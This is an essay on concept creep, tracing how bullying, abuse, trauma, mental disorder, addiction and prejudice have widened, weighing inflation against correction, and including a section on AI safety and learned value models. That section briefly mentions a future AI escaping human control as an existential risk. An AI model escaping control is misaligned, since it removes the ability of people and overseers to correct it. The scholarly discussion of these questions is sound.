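# Concept creep: how the meanings of harm, abuse, trauma and prejudice have changed, and what this shows about learning human values

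## How six concepts of harm widened

Concept creep is the gradual widening of harm-related concepts, such as abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice, to cover more kinds of cases and milder ones. Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, named it in a 2016 paper that traced six concepts through the psychology and psychiatry literature. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt reprinted long extracts from the paper for a wider readership in *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus* (2016).

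Bullying shows the change on a small scale. Suppose a fourteen-year-old, egged on by friends, posts one humiliating picture of a less popular classmate in a group chat, where others are sure to pass it on, and never does anything like it again. Dan Olweus, who began the systematic study of bullying in Scandinavian schools in the 1970s, wrote in 1978 that aggression had to be intentional, repeated and directed at someone with less power than the aggressor to count as bullying. The *Handbook on Bullying Prevention* (2025) explains that these conditions were meant to separate bullying from play, one-time acts and aggression between equals. The classmate has less power, but the poster may have cared more about the friends' approval than about the classmate's distress, and the picture was posted only once, so this nasty act is not bullying under Olweus's conditions.

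In 2023 a working group of UNESCO and the World Anti-Bullying Forum agreed on a new definition, which appears in the UNESCO Chair on Bullying and Cyberbullying's *School Bullying, An Inclusive Definition* (2024). It describes bullying as "often repeated", so repetition is not required. The notes to the definition allow that a single harmful post can count if others are likely to share it, and that a child may take part out of loyalty to a group. The definition still includes an imbalance of power, but the classmate's low standing would meet that condition, so the same picture can now count as bullying.

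Haslam distinguished two directions of widening. In horizontal creep, a concept comes to cover a new kind of case as well as the old ones. "Refugee", for example, once meant people who fled conflict and now also covers people displaced by environmental catastrophe. In vertical creep, a concept comes to cover less severe cases of the same kind as well, as when new diagnostic criteria include people with less disabling symptoms. A concept can widen in both directions at once, as in the group-chat picture, where online conduct is a new kind of case and a single act is a milder case than a campaign. Linguists have long known of similar changes in ordinary words. *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English* (Vylomova and Haslam, 2021) compares horizontal creep to the history of "bird", which once meant only a young bird, and vertical creep to that of "astonish", which goes back to a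 verb meaning to strike with thunder. Haslam added the claim that concepts of harm in particular have widened over the same few decades.

### Bullying and abuse

In the 1990s scholars extended the concept of bullying from playgrounds to workplaces, an example of horizontal creep. *Workplace bullying mobbing and general harassment* quotes a widely used definition that adapts Olweus's to adults. It covers people who "systematically and over a long period of time" perceive themselves as the targets of negative treatment and have difficulty defending themselves. This definition keeps Olweus's criteria of persistence and unequal power, but it drops intention and adds the target's perception. Haslam classed the loss of intention as vertical creep, along with the acceptance of single acts and of aggression between equals. He also classed growing deference to the victim's view as vertical creep,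 and could cite Olweus, who wrote in 2013 that the targeted student should have the final say on whether a power imbalance exists.

The early concept of bullying was somewhat broader than this history suggests. Olweus also wrote in 2013 that he had never thought repetition absolutely necessary and had included it to keep out trivial incidents. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021), in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, list shunning among the later, horizontal additions to bullying, but the 1978 definition already covered indirect aggression. Olweus's article for American educators, *A Profile of Bullying at School* (ASCD, 2003), counts spreading rumours and deliberately leaving someone out among the ordinary forms of bullying. The Conversation's *Do we claim bullying too often* describes how researchers stretched the imbalance of power to include differences in popularity or technical skill,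 but Olweus's list included status from the start. The clearest changes are that the concept spread to adults and the internet, and that the rules on intention and repetition loosened.

Current definitions of bullying also differ. New Jersey's *Harassment, Intimidation and Bullying (HIB)* gives a legal definition that covers "a single incident or a series of incidents", so one shove in a corridor can qualify if it meets the statute's other conditions. The UNESCO group says a single offline incident is not necessarily bullying, though a school should still deal with it.

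The concept of abuse has widened mostly horizontally, to cover new kinds of behaviour. The classic psychological studies, as Haslam describes them, recognised physical abuse, the intentional infliction of bodily harm, and sexual abuse, and they looked mainly at what adults did to children. Haslam gives no exact date for this early concept, but the field's main journal, which began in 1976, was called *Child Abuse and Neglect*, which suggests that the two were seen as separate. In 1991 Cicchetti and Barnett's taxonomy of child abuse included physical neglect as a subtype. By 1996 Thompson and Kaplan were writing about emotional abuse, which needs no bodily contact and can mean being degrading, possessive or emotionally unresponsive; researchers commonly studied it between adult partners. In 2005 Goldsmith and Freyd treated emotional neglect as a form of emotional abuse. Haslam counted three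 horizontal steps, from bodily to non-bodily harm, from children to adults, and from acts to omissions.

He was more tentative about vertical creep, suggesting that these additions may have brought it too. It is harder to settle whether a remark was humiliation or teasing than whether someone was hit. One popular questionnaire asked adults whether as children they had felt "unwanted or emotionally neglected", and people with very different childhoods could answer yes. The concept of abuse has also not absorbed neglect everywhere. The World Health Organization's 2006 definition, quoted by the Australian Institute of Family Studies (AIFS), covers emotional ill-treatment and negligent treatment as well as violence, but the term it defines is still "child abuse and neglect".

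### Trauma and the stressor criterion

Changes in the meaning of trauma can be traced through the wording of several revisions to one rule in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which sets out the American Psychiatric Association's criteria for each diagnosis.

For most of its history, "trauma" meant a physical wound. Haslam and McGrath (2020), in *The Creeping Concept of Trauma*, quote a German pathologist who in 1884 described trauma "in its broadest sense" as any external attack that forcibly altered the body. Sigmund Freud and Pierre Janet began to write of psychological wounds near the end of that century, but the bodily meaning persisted in psychiatry for decades. The first DSM, in 1952, used "trauma" and related words 76 times, almost always about head injuries. In 1980 the third edition, DSM-III, introduced post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which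 could follow a trauma that involved no physical damage. Haslam and McGrath treat the move from body to mind as a model case of horizontal creep because it doesn't imply that the new injuries are milder than the old ones.

PTSD is unusual among diagnoses because its criteria include a cause. The stressor criterion, or criterion A, requires that the patient has been exposed to a certain kind of event. In the wording below, the 1980 version comes from Haslam's 2016 paper, the 1987 version from Haslam and McGrath, the 1994 version from *The importance of the concepts of disaster, catastrophe, violence, trauma and barbarism*, and the 2013 version from *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in the DSM-5*.

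| Edition | What counts as a traumatic event | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| DSM-III (1980) | An event "outside the range of usual human experience" that would distress almost everyone. Rape, assault, combat, torture, natural disasters and car accidents generally qualify; simple bereavement, chronic illness, business losses and marital conflict generally do not. | Horizontal, from the older bodily sense |
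| DSM-III-R (1987) | Also events that befell friends or relatives, whether the patient saw them or learned of them later. | Wider, vertical |
| DSM-IV (1994) | An event the person "experienced, witnessed, or been confronted with", involving death, serious injury or a threat to physical integrity, to oneself or others. The person must have reacted with "intense fear, helplessness or horror". | Wider on events, narrower on reactions |
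| DSM-5 (2013) | Exposure to "actual or threatened death, serious injury, or sexual violence". No particular reaction required. | Narrower on events, wider on reactions |

The largest step was the removal of the phrase about usual human experience. *Treating PTSD* and *Can PTSD be prevented?* both attribute this to research finding that traumatic events were fairly common. The 1980 text had confused rarity with severity, since its list of qualifying events included car accidents, which can be severe but are not rare. Haslam and McGrath still call the change vertical, because more ordinary adversities now qualified, and they also count the move from direct to indirect experience as vertical. A 2001 study found that 89.6% of Americans had been through a traumatic event by the definition then in force. The psychologist Richard McNally was already complaining of "conceptual bracket creep" in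 2004, twelve years before Haslam's paper.

Scholars disagree about how DSM-IV changed the definition of trauma. Haslam and McGrath see a shift from the objective severity of the event towards the person's distress. *The importance of the concepts of disaster, catastrophe, violence, trauma and barbarism* describes an attempt in the same edition to define the event objectively, by tying it to death, injury or bodily threat. Each reading fits one half of the criterion, which required both a qualifying event and a particular reaction to it. Logically, the required reaction excluded some people, but the range of qualifying events had grown.

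DSM-5 then partly reversed this widening. Its revisers removed the vague phrase "threat to physical integrity" and limited medical traumas to sudden catastrophes such as waking during surgery. Terminal cancer no longer qualified, however distressing, and neither did divorce or the loss of a job. The revisers also dropped the required reaction, because it had turned out that many traumatised people, especially soldiers, didn't have it. Specialists still disagree about the criterion, and *Beyond Criterion A* lists some who would widen it, narrow it, abolish it or leave it alone. Not all of psychiatry followed the American wording. The World Health Organization's ICD-10, in use over much of the same period, required an event of "an exceptionally threatening or catastrophic nature" that was likely to distress almost anyone.

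Definitions outside the manual went further. The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration counts as trauma any event, series of events or set of circumstances that a person experiences as physically or emotionally harmful or threatening and that has lasting adverse effects. Haslam remarked that such a trauma need not threaten life or limb or be unusual, and need only be felt as harmful. This last point slightly overstates the case, because the definition also requires lasting effects. In the 1990s scholars in the humanities began to write of cultural and intergenerational trauma, which groups carry long after the events. Haslam and McGrath class this as horizontal creep, from individuals to collectives. *Revisiting the exposure criterion for PTSD* observes that people also call minor setbacks traumatic in everyday speech, a usage that no edition of the DSM has supported.

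### Mental disorder, addiction and prejudice

The DSM is also the main evidence that the concept of mental disorder as a whole has widened. The 1952 edition had seven groups of disorders, including brain disorders, psychoses, neuroses and personality disorders. Haslam listed insomniacs, bulimics, dyslexic children and shy adults as people who would not have had a diagnosis under that edition but could have had one in 1980. This is horizontal creep, because sleep, eating and learning were new subjects for the manual. As examples of vertical creep, he pointed to milder conditions related to known ones, such as Asperger's syndrome (related to autism) and cyclothymia (related to bipolar disorder).

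Later evidence went largely against the vertical claim. Fabiano and Haslam (2020) pooled studies that had diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the manual, so that only the criteria varied, and found no general loosening between DSM-III and DSM-5. Haslam and colleagues note that some diagnoses did expand, including attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, autism and certain eating and substance use disorders. They suggest that the invention of new kinds of disorder may have mattered more than lower thresholds for old ones. The pooled studies are better evidence than a comparison of definitions by eye. Mental disorder is therefore a clear case of horizontal creep, though only some diagnoses show vertical creep.

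In the first half of the twentieth century, doctors used "addiction" to mean physiological dependence on a substance, marked by tolerance (needing ever more of it) and withdrawal (feeling unwell when the supply stops). The concept crept horizontally when researchers proposed addictions to gambling and the internet, which involve no substance, and DSM-5 put gambling disorder in the same chapter as substance use disorders. It crept vertically with "soft" addictions (Wright, 2006), habits that use up some time or money but lack the compulsion of typical addictions. The starting date matters more here than for the other concepts. English speakers used "addiction" for devotion to almost any pursuit well before doctors tied the word to drugs, so a history that began in 1600 would show the meaning narrowing and then partly widening again.

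Accounts of prejudice usually start with Gordon Allport, who in 1954 defined it as "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization", a definition that Sibley and Barlow (2016) find in many later textbooks. Early researchers mainly studied racism, including anti-Semitism. Later researchers widened the concept horizontally by adding prejudice over sexual orientation, gender identity, religion, appearance and even species. The attitudes that counted as prejudice then changed too. By 1986 psychologists were distinguishing "old-fashioned" racism, the open endorsement of bigoted statements, from "modern" racism, in which people deny that racism persists and oppose affirmative action. Researchers of aversive prejudice included people who sincerely disown prejudice but feel uneasy around members of another race, and researchers of implicit prejudice added unconscious associations,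 which they measure with timed sorting tasks. From 2007, microaggression researchers also counted slights that the target perceives as prejudiced even when the speaker denies it.

Haslam and McGrath treat the inclusion of microaggressions as vertical creep because they are subtler than open bigotry. But Allport's definition required antipathy, and unease or an unconscious association is arguably a different state of mind, not a weaker form of antipathy. Vertical and horizontal creep are easiest to tell apart where severity has a natural scale, such as the number of attacks or the danger of an event, but prejudice has no such scale. Haslam wrote that each extension of the concept of prejudice was arguably well justified.

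### Words, concepts, conceptions and cases

Several different things can change in histories like these, and a change in one is poor evidence of a change in another.

Sometimes only the word changes. Before 1980, doctors used the terms "shell shock" and "combat fatigue" for patterns of symptoms similar to those that DSM-III named PTSD. A concept changes when people begin to sort cases by a different idea, even if they keep the word. For example, "trauma" names two concepts, a wound to the body and an injury to the mind, and surgeons still use the first.

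A conception is a particular account of what falls under a concept, and it can change while the concept stays the same. The UNESCO group, for example, offered its definition of bullying as a revision that reflected a better understanding of something schools already knew. If Olweus's conditions and the new definition are two conceptions of one concept, at least one of them is wrong about the picture in the group chat, but if they express two concepts, both verdicts can be true.

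Haslam claims that the extensions of harm-related concepts, meaning the sets of cases they apply to, have grown because the concepts' boundaries have moved. But the number of reported cases can rise even if the boundaries stay the same. The ASCD article reports that Olweus put the same questions to Scandinavian pupils in 1983 and 2001, and that the share who were victims rose by about 50 percent and the share involved in bullying at least once a week by about 65 percent. Olweus concluded that society had changed for the worse. Pupils may read the same question differently after two decades of campaigns against bullying, however, so keeping the wording fixed is not quite enough to establish that conclusion. The article warns that public attention and familiarity with the concept can affect answers, though it is discussing comparisons between countries.

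A learned value model is the part of an AI system trained on human text or judgments to distinguish good from bad, or harmful from harmless. It infers the boundary from examples rather than from a written rule. The model would tend to classify the picture in the group chat as bullying if the people who labelled its examples followed the 2023 definition, but not if they followed Olweus's 1978 conditions. Text from several decades uses the same word in both senses, often without indicating which is meant. Vylomova and Haslam made use of this dependence on training data by training separate language models on texts from different periods, so that each would learn the associations a word had in its period. A developer who trains a value model on human writing therefore adopts one period's concept of harm, or a blend of several, whether or not they chose it.

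Haslam called for an ambivalent verdict on concept creep, and he told McBain (2022), in *How "trauma" became a front in the culture war*, that he had not been criticising people who use "trauma" broadly. Others have taken firmer positions. One is that the concepts have been inflated and now class ordinary frictions and upsets with serious harm. Another is that the wider concepts correct earlier ones that left out real suffering. Cikara takes a view close to this in *Concept Expansion as a Source of Empowerment*, accepting Haslam's evidence of expansion and seeing a gain in it. A third, based on experiments by Levari and colleagues (2018), is that people widen a category, often without noticing, when clear cases of it become rare.

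## The view that harm concepts have been inflated

In 1993 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a US senator, complained that his country was "defining deviancy down". He meant that Americans, faced with rising crime and disorder, had come to accept behaviour they would once have thought pathological. Haslam began the 2016 paper with this complaint and argued that psychology had since done the opposite, by widening its concepts of harm and disorder to include much that people used to find unremarkable. Critics who call this trend inflation think the concepts have widened mainly because of changes in culture and incentives, not because anyone discovered more harm, and have become less useful as a result.

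Haslam meant "concept creep" as a description, and his own verdict on the trend was ambivalent. But he warned of "virtuous but impotent victimhood". He ended by asking whether we would be content for most friction between people to count as abuse or bullying, and for mental disorder to be more common than its absence. People who think the answer is obviously no have taken much of their argument from him.

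### Culture, incentives and advocacy

Haslam's main explanation was that people had become more sensitive to harm. He drew on the sociologist Frank Furedi, who sees a growing preoccupation with vulnerability and risk in Western societies, and on the psychologist Steven Pinker's account of how the rights movements of the 1960s turned people against treatment they had previously tolerated. People who worry more about harm will notice milder cases and look for new kinds, which would explain creep in both directions. This explanation would be circular without evidence of greater sensitivity other than the wider concepts themselves. Haslam and colleagues cite some evidence of this kind from a study of digitised books, which found that words to do with harm became much more common from about 1980 while other moral vocabulary did not.

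Researchers also have reasons to widen a concept that have little to do with sensitivity. Haslam compared successful concepts to successful species, which spread into new habitats. Research on bullying among children was successful in the 1970s and 1980s, and scholars of the workplace may have borrowed the concept partly for that reason, since a familiar term presumably brings readers and funding. In psychiatry, sociologists point to professional bodies, drug companies, insurers and patient groups, many of which can gain from a new diagnosis. These incentives don't show that the wider concepts are mistaken, since a company can also profit from a sound diagnosis.

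Advocates sometimes widen concepts on purpose. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such people "opprobrium entrepreneurs" because they try to extend people's existing disapproval of one thing to other conduct. From the 1980s, for example, feminist networks in many countries presented violence against women as a violation of human rights, and more people mobilised against it. Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, cites this campaign and a harsher account by the philosopher Spencer Case, who defines concept inflation as loosening the use of an emotional word "in order to manipulate an audience". Case's definition assumes a bad motive, but the campaigners presumably believed their claim.

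Haidt interprets the trend politically. He argues that concepts creep to the left and that people use them as weapons in arguments on campus. He considers the growing deference to the victim's perception the most important change. If feeling harmed is enough to have been harmed, he reasons, then anyone can claim to have suffered trauma and demand punishment for whoever caused it, and everyone else will start to watch what they say. In *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018), Haidt and the free-speech campaigner Greg Lukianoff added that such ideas make students more fragile, and linked the ideas to safe spaces and trigger warnings.

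This reading fits the six concepts Haslam chose better than it fits harm concepts in general. Kitsik points out that conservatives have widened "censorship", "silencing" and "cancelling", while progressives complain that people use those words too loosely. Haslam and colleagues note that much of the criticism of psychiatric expansion has come from the left, where critics blame drug companies. In a reply to Haslam, Niemi and Young (2016) argue that people identify victims to resist whatever they see as unjust, so concern about harm does not belong to any one political agenda.

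### Information and attention

Even if culture and politics did drive the widening, critics need a further argument to show that the wider concepts work less well. The usual one is that a listener learns less from a word that applies to more cases. Suppose a school records 1,000 quarrels in a year, of which 50 meet a strict definition of bullying and 250 meet a loose one. A parent who hears that a quarrel was bullying can narrow it down to 50 possibilities under the strict definition but only to 250 under the loose one. In information theory, the word conveys about 4.3 bits under the strict definition (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000/50) and 2 bits under the loose one. The loose definition makes the opposite statement more informative, because hearing that a quarrel was *not* bullying rules out 250 possibilities instead of 50. But people mostly use these words to accuse or diagnose, so they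 will notice the loss more than this gain.

Scholars had this dispute over "racism" well before Haslam's paper. The sociologists Robert Miles and Malcolm Brown recount that after the Second World War, the word mostly referred to the belief that some races are naturally superior to others. Later it came to cover any process that keeps a subordinate group excluded, intentionally or not. Miles and Brown summed up the reasoning behind such extensions as "*x* is what matters, therefore *x* is racism". The philosopher Lawrence Blum objected in 2002 that people were using "racism" for almost anything that goes wrong in matters of race. He would keep the word for antipathy towards a racial group and for treating a group as inferior, and use terms such as racial insensitivity or racial ignorance for other faults. This would make each term more precise, but those who extended "racism" wanted the word's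 force, and the cases Blum leaves out would lose it.

Other philosophers have made similar complaints. Case worries about the broader use of "gaslighting", because English has no other convenient word for what it used to mean. Ishani Maitra asks whether "sexual harassment" should cover both a boss demanding sex in return for a promotion and a hostile workplace, since these may be different wrongs that need different responses.

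Kitsik doubts that wide terms confuse people in this way. Spanish speakers use one word, *dedos*, for fingers and toes without confusing the two. Speakers who need a finer distinction can say "street harassment" or "slightly racist", or coin a new term. Kitsik makes the same point against defenders of wide concepts, who argue that victims could not describe what had happened to them until the concept widened. In Kitsik's view, victims could have used a longer phrase. These arguments seem right about conversation, where a listener can ask what the speaker means, but they are less convincing about statistics and headlines, where the word often appears alone. For instance, the 2001 figure for Americans who had been through a traumatic event does not show how many had survived a rape or a battle.

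Kitsik argues that the two sides disagree about how a community should divide its attention, including its money and time as well as its thoughts. Words such as "harassment" direct attention in two ways. They arouse emotion, and emotional words are hard to ignore. In one experiment, people took longer to name the ink colour of words like "crash" and "fear" than of words like "clock" and "gate". They also trigger commitments. If a university has publicly promised to act on sexual harassment, and people begin to apply the term to a new kind of conduct, the rector has to deal with that conduct whatever the rector feels about the word. The evidence that emotion has this effect is rather weak, since a brief delay in naming a colour doesn't show that public priorities will change, and Kitsik allows that a word like "racism" can also make people defensive or turn them away. The argument about commitments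 is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to the word.

This gives critics a better argument than the one about information. Nobody can give priority to everything, so if a concept expands to include many milder cases, the worst ones may get less priority. Haslam worried that a wider concept of mental disorder could draw resources away from people with severe conditions. But the argument assumes that the added cases matter less, and those who see the wider concepts as a moral correction deny this.

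### "Safety" in artificial intelligence

A dispute about AI also concerns how attention is divided. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the concept of safety has crept as engineers and governments have applied it to AI systems. They start from safety science, the engineering discipline behind the standards for cars, aircraft and power plants. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, and harm to health mostly means death, bodily injury and severe psychological damage.

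Compared with this, they find horizontal creep towards systemic injustice, such as hiring software that disadvantages people because of their race or sex, and towards existential risk, the possibility that a future AI system escapes human control and ends humanity or its prospects. They find vertical creep towards emotional wellbeing, as when researchers propose testing whether chatbots leave users anxious or dependent. The discussion paper for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit already listed bias and disrupted labour markets alongside misuse and loss of control.

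Fearnley and Habli take no side on whether this is progress. They think a wide concept encourages developers to consider more of the ways a system can do damage, and to state which of these they have guarded against. But it has also split the field into factions and can overload it. The philosopher John Tasioulas remarked that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination and retrain people who had lost their jobs. If nobody is sure what safety includes, a company can also more easily deceive people by presenting a general improvement in its model as an advance in safety.

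The comparison with safety science differs somewhat from Haslam's histories. Bullying researchers widened a concept they already used, whereas many people who worry about AI and human extinction came to the subject through philosophy or social movements rather than engineering. Part of the apparent creep may therefore come from different communities using the same word. Extinction is also an odd example of a new kind of harm, because safety engineers have always tried to prevent deaths. Fearnley and Habli count it as new because existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create anything of value.

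### Who holds broad concepts of harm

If sensitivity to harm or left-wing politics drives concept creep, people who differ in these respects should differ in how widely they apply the concepts. McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, built a questionnaire to measure that breadth. They wrote 66 very short stories about possible cases of bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma, and kept the ten for each concept that worked best together. In one story, a fifteen-year-old whose family has moved for his father's new job finds it hard to make friends at school. In another, a woman in a shopping mall unknowingly clutches her purse as two African American men walk towards her. Respondents rate from 1 to 6 how strongly they agree that the first story is an example of trauma and the second of prejudice. A respondent's harm concept breadth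 is their average rating over all 40 stories.

McGrath and Haslam gave the stories to two samples of American online workers (350 and 301 people) and to 341 psychology undergraduates, most of them of Asian or Anglo-Australian background. People with a broad concept of one kind of harm tended to have broad concepts of the others. The correlations ranged from .23 to .50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Even for bullying and mental disorder, which have little in common, the correlation was .32 in the second American sample and .23 among the students.

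A general tendency to agree with questionnaire items could produce the same pattern, because agreeing always counts as having a broader concept. To check whether some people have wide categories in general, McGrath and Haslam also asked 17 questions about harmless borderline cases, such as whether yeast is an animal and whether chess is a sport. People who said yes more often had slightly broader harm concepts in the American sample (.22) and slightly narrower ones in the student sample (−.12). So the common factor seems to be related to harm.

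Liberalism correlated fairly strongly with concept breadth among the American adults (.40) but only at .16 among the students, where the link was no longer significant once other traits entered the analysis. Women had somewhat broader concepts than men in both groups, by 0.18 and 0.27 points on the six-point scale. Among the students, breadth correlated with feeling concern for others (.21) but not with habitually taking another person's point of view (.01).

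Some of these results fit poorly with Lukianoff and Haidt's account. People with broad concepts were not especially sensitive to injustice against themselves (.03), though they were a little more sensitive to injustice against others (.18). Age made no significant difference (−.10), although McGrath and Haslam had expected older people to keep the narrower concepts they grew up with. They caution that a 65-year-old who does paid tasks online may not be typical of that age group. In Sherwood (2025), a doctoral dissertation, older participants were if anything more supportive of wider concepts, and the main predictors were empathy and left-wing authoritarianism. Other research has found that young people have broader concepts of mental illness specifically. One result does support the fragility view, as students who were more prone to negative emotions also had broader concepts (.20).

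Differences between people today are only indirect evidence about historical change. Adults differ in height largely because of their genes, but average height rose over the past century largely because of better nutrition. Similarly, politics might explain why one American has a broader concept of trauma than another, while something else explains why both have broader concepts than their grandparents had. The lack of an age difference doesn't count against creep either. If old and young people revise their concepts together as usage changes, a survey taken in one year will show no gap between them, however much their concepts have changed.

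### Experiments on the effects of broad concepts

Critics also predict that wider concepts will lead people to take serious harms less seriously. Dakin, McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*, tested this in five studies with 1,819 Americans, who learned about workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment from examples that were marginal, severe or mixed. In every study, people who saw marginal examples judged the harm less serious than people who saw severe ones. This is unsurprising, because people who have seen only mild cases have reason to think the harm is mild. The mixed examples are closer to real concept creep, in which the concept still includes the severe cases. Dakin and colleagues expected marginal examples in the mix to lower perceived seriousness by more than their proportion would predict, but they did not consistently find this.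 A few marginal cases probably don't make a harm seem much less serious, though a large number might.

Haslam also told the New Statesman (2022) that calling more interactions abusive "turns up the temperature" and adds to political polarisation. Chan and Haslam (2019), in *Broad concepts of sexism predict polarized moral judgments of victims and perpetrators*, asked 201 Americans about an incident of sexism at work. People with broader concepts of sexual harassment and gender discrimination were more likely to think that the woman was harmed and deserved compensation, and that the men acted deliberately and deserved punishment. The breadth of respondents' concepts predicted their concern for the woman and condemnation of the men better than their politics or sex did. This correlation doesn't show whether the respondents with broader concepts were polarised or right, because that depends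 on how bad the incident was.

More worryingly, a broad concept of trauma may make people less resilient. The philosopher Ian Hacking described "looping effects", in which people who accept a label come to see themselves differently and even change their behavior. Jones and McNally looked for something like this in *Does broadening one's concept of trauma undermine resilience?* (2020). They randomly assigned participants to tasks that encouraged either a narrow or a broad idea of trauma, showed them a film clip of a mutilated corpse, and asked about symptoms some days later. People with broader concepts felt worse during the film and were more likely to call it a personal trauma. Those who called it a trauma reported more distress afterwards, including nightmares and intrusive memories.

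However, the evidence that the concept caused the distress is weak. The tasks changed people's concepts, but their effects on the other outcomes were only indirect. Researchers estimate an indirect effect by combining two links, here from the task to the concept and from the concept to the distress. Random assignment prevents confounding only in the first link. An anxious person might both have a broad concept of trauma and sleep badly after seeing a corpse, as Jones and McNally acknowledge.

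There is also evidence that broad concepts do some good. Tse and Haslam (2021), in *Inclusiveness of the Concept of Mental Disorder and Differences in Help-Seeking*, surveyed 102 Asian Americans and 110 White Americans. People who counted more of ten borderline cases as mental disorders had more favourable attitudes to seeking professional help, though the correlation was small (.21). Asian Americans had narrower concepts on average, which accounted statistically for about a sixth of the difference in attitudes between the two groups. Because this was a survey and not an experiment, it can't show that broader concepts caused the more favourable attitudes. People who distrust psychiatry, for example, might both define disorder narrowly and avoid treatment. The survey also did not ask whether anyone had gone to a therapist.

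Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health*, ran two experiments, with 261 and 684 Americans. Participants read about people with borderline symptoms of a disorder, and half of them also read that the person had been diagnosed. The diagnosis made participants more likely to think that the person needed professional treatment in both experiments, but increased their empathy only in the first. In the second, it also made them think that the person had less control over the problem, so the label may have discouraged the belief that people can do something for themselves. Both effects were small. On five-point scales, the perceived need for treatment rose from 3.91 to 4.05 and perceived control fell from 3.17 to 3.01. Participants were also judging other people, and those who receive such a diagnosis themselves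 may react differently.

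## The view that wider concepts correct earlier errors

Defenders of the wider concepts accept that people now apply words such as "abuse" to more cases than they did in 1970. They think many of the added cases were already abuse then, but people overlooked or excused them. If the defenders are right, it is harder to complain that the added cases take attention away from real abuse.

### Better conceptions and missing names

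The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams gave this idea an influential form. In *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), she argues that moral beliefs improve when people deepen their grasp of moral concepts they already have, and that practices improve when people build this deeper understanding into their behaviour and institutions. She doubts that anyone could introduce a wholly new moral concept, since nobody would see why it mattered. On this view, the concept stays the same while people's conception of it improves. A parent in 1950 who thought abuse meant only beatings had the concept of abuse but a poor conception of it, because they had not understood how years of contempt harm a child.

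People can also get better at spotting cases without revising their conception. In October 2017 millions of people posted about sexual harassment and assault under the hashtag #MeToo. Many described conduct that already met the usual definitions, so the number of known cases grew even where the concept did not widen.

People sometimes lack a word for a wrong done to them. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes the case of Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly groped her. When she claimed unemployment benefit, an investigator asked why she had left. Ashamed and unable to describe what had happened, Wood said her reasons were personal, and the office refused her claim. Women who took up her case found that they all had similar stories, and they chose the name "sexual harassment". Fricker calls this a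 hermeneutical injustice, in which a gap in a society's shared ideas leaves someone unable to make sense of an experience or explain it to others.

Kitsik's objection that victims could have used a longer phrase is partly convincing here, because Wood knew what the professor had done. But a benefits office sorts claims into recognised reasons for leaving a job, and a longer description might not have counted as one. The new name also changed how people understood the older concept of sex discrimination, which federal law had banned in employment since 1964. American courts came to treat sexual harassment as a form of sex discrimination, and the Supreme Court endorsed this in 1986.

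Cikara's reply to Haslam is more about the effects of wider concepts than their accuracy. Haslam feared that people who come to see themselves as victims would feel less able to act. Cikara expects the opposite for prejudice. Someone who can't tell whether a colleague's remark was a slight may feel anxious and start avoiding such colleagues. If they can call the remark prejudice, anger is likely to replace the anxiety, and anger motivates people to act together. The colleague, who perhaps meant no harm, learns why the conversation went badly, and bystanders may step in.

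Cikara's evidence for this is indirect, because none of the experiments Cikara cites widened anyone's concept of prejudice. In some, people who put their emotions into words felt them less strongly. In another, women became more willing to take collective action after encountering openly hostile sexism, and less willing after encountering the paternalistic kind. Even if a wider concept does embolden people, it could still be wrong about particular cases, just as a false accusation can rally a crowd. Showing that an earlier concept was mistaken requires a different kind of evidence, and the history of rape law provides an unusual amount of it because judges had to write down their reasons.

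### The marital exemption in rape law

Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English chief justice, wrote in a treatise published in 1736, after his death, that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. Hale reasoned that by marrying she had given herself to him in a way "which she cannot retract". In *R v R* (1991), the House of Lords found no similar statement by any earlier English commentator, and no reported case that examined the rule for over 150 years afterwards. American courts and legislatures also adopted the rule, and in *People v. Liberta* (1984) the New York Court of Appeals counted more than 40 states that still had some form of marital exemption.

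English judges weakened the marital rape exemption before they abolished it. The European Court of Human Rights traces the steps in *Case of S.W. v. the United Kingdom* (1995). In 1949 a trial court held that a husband lost his immunity once a court order had released his wife from living with him. In 1976 the Court of Appeal accepted that a couple could end the wife's implied consent by agreement. The defendant in *R v R* had forced his way into his parents-in-law's house, where his wife had gone to live, and tried to rape her. In March 1991 the Court of Appeal upheld his conviction, calling the exemption a "common law fiction" that had become "anachronistic and offensive", and the House of Lords agreed that October.

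In the New York case, Mario Liberta had raped his wife in a motel room in front of their small son, while a court order required him to stay away from her. Because of the order, the law treated him as unmarried. He argued that it was unequal to punish him for something that most husbands could do without being punished. The judges agreed that the distinction was irrational, but they removed the exemption for husbands and upheld his conviction.

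They also answered its modern defenders. Some defenders appealed to privacy, but the judges replied that privacy protects what spouses do by consent, and that no husband could use it to excuse a beating. Others feared that prosecutions would prevent couples from reconciling, but the judges thought the rape itself disrupted the marriage. Defenders also said that the crime would be hard to prove and that vindictive wives would invent it. The judges noted that lack of consent is often hard to prove in rape cases generally, and saw no reason to think wives more likely to lie than other women. They answered the claim that rape by a husband is less serious by citing studies which found that it is frequently very violent and generally more traumatic than other rape.

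Some evidence suggests that the old rule's defenders had a different concept of rape, one that excluded wives, rather than misapplying the same concept. The New York judges observed that rape laws had historically protected women's chastity, and with it their value as property to fathers and husbands. If rape meant damaging another man's property, a husband could not rape his wife, because she counted as his own. New York's statute also built the exemption into its definition of "female", which for the purposes of rape meant a woman not married to the accused.

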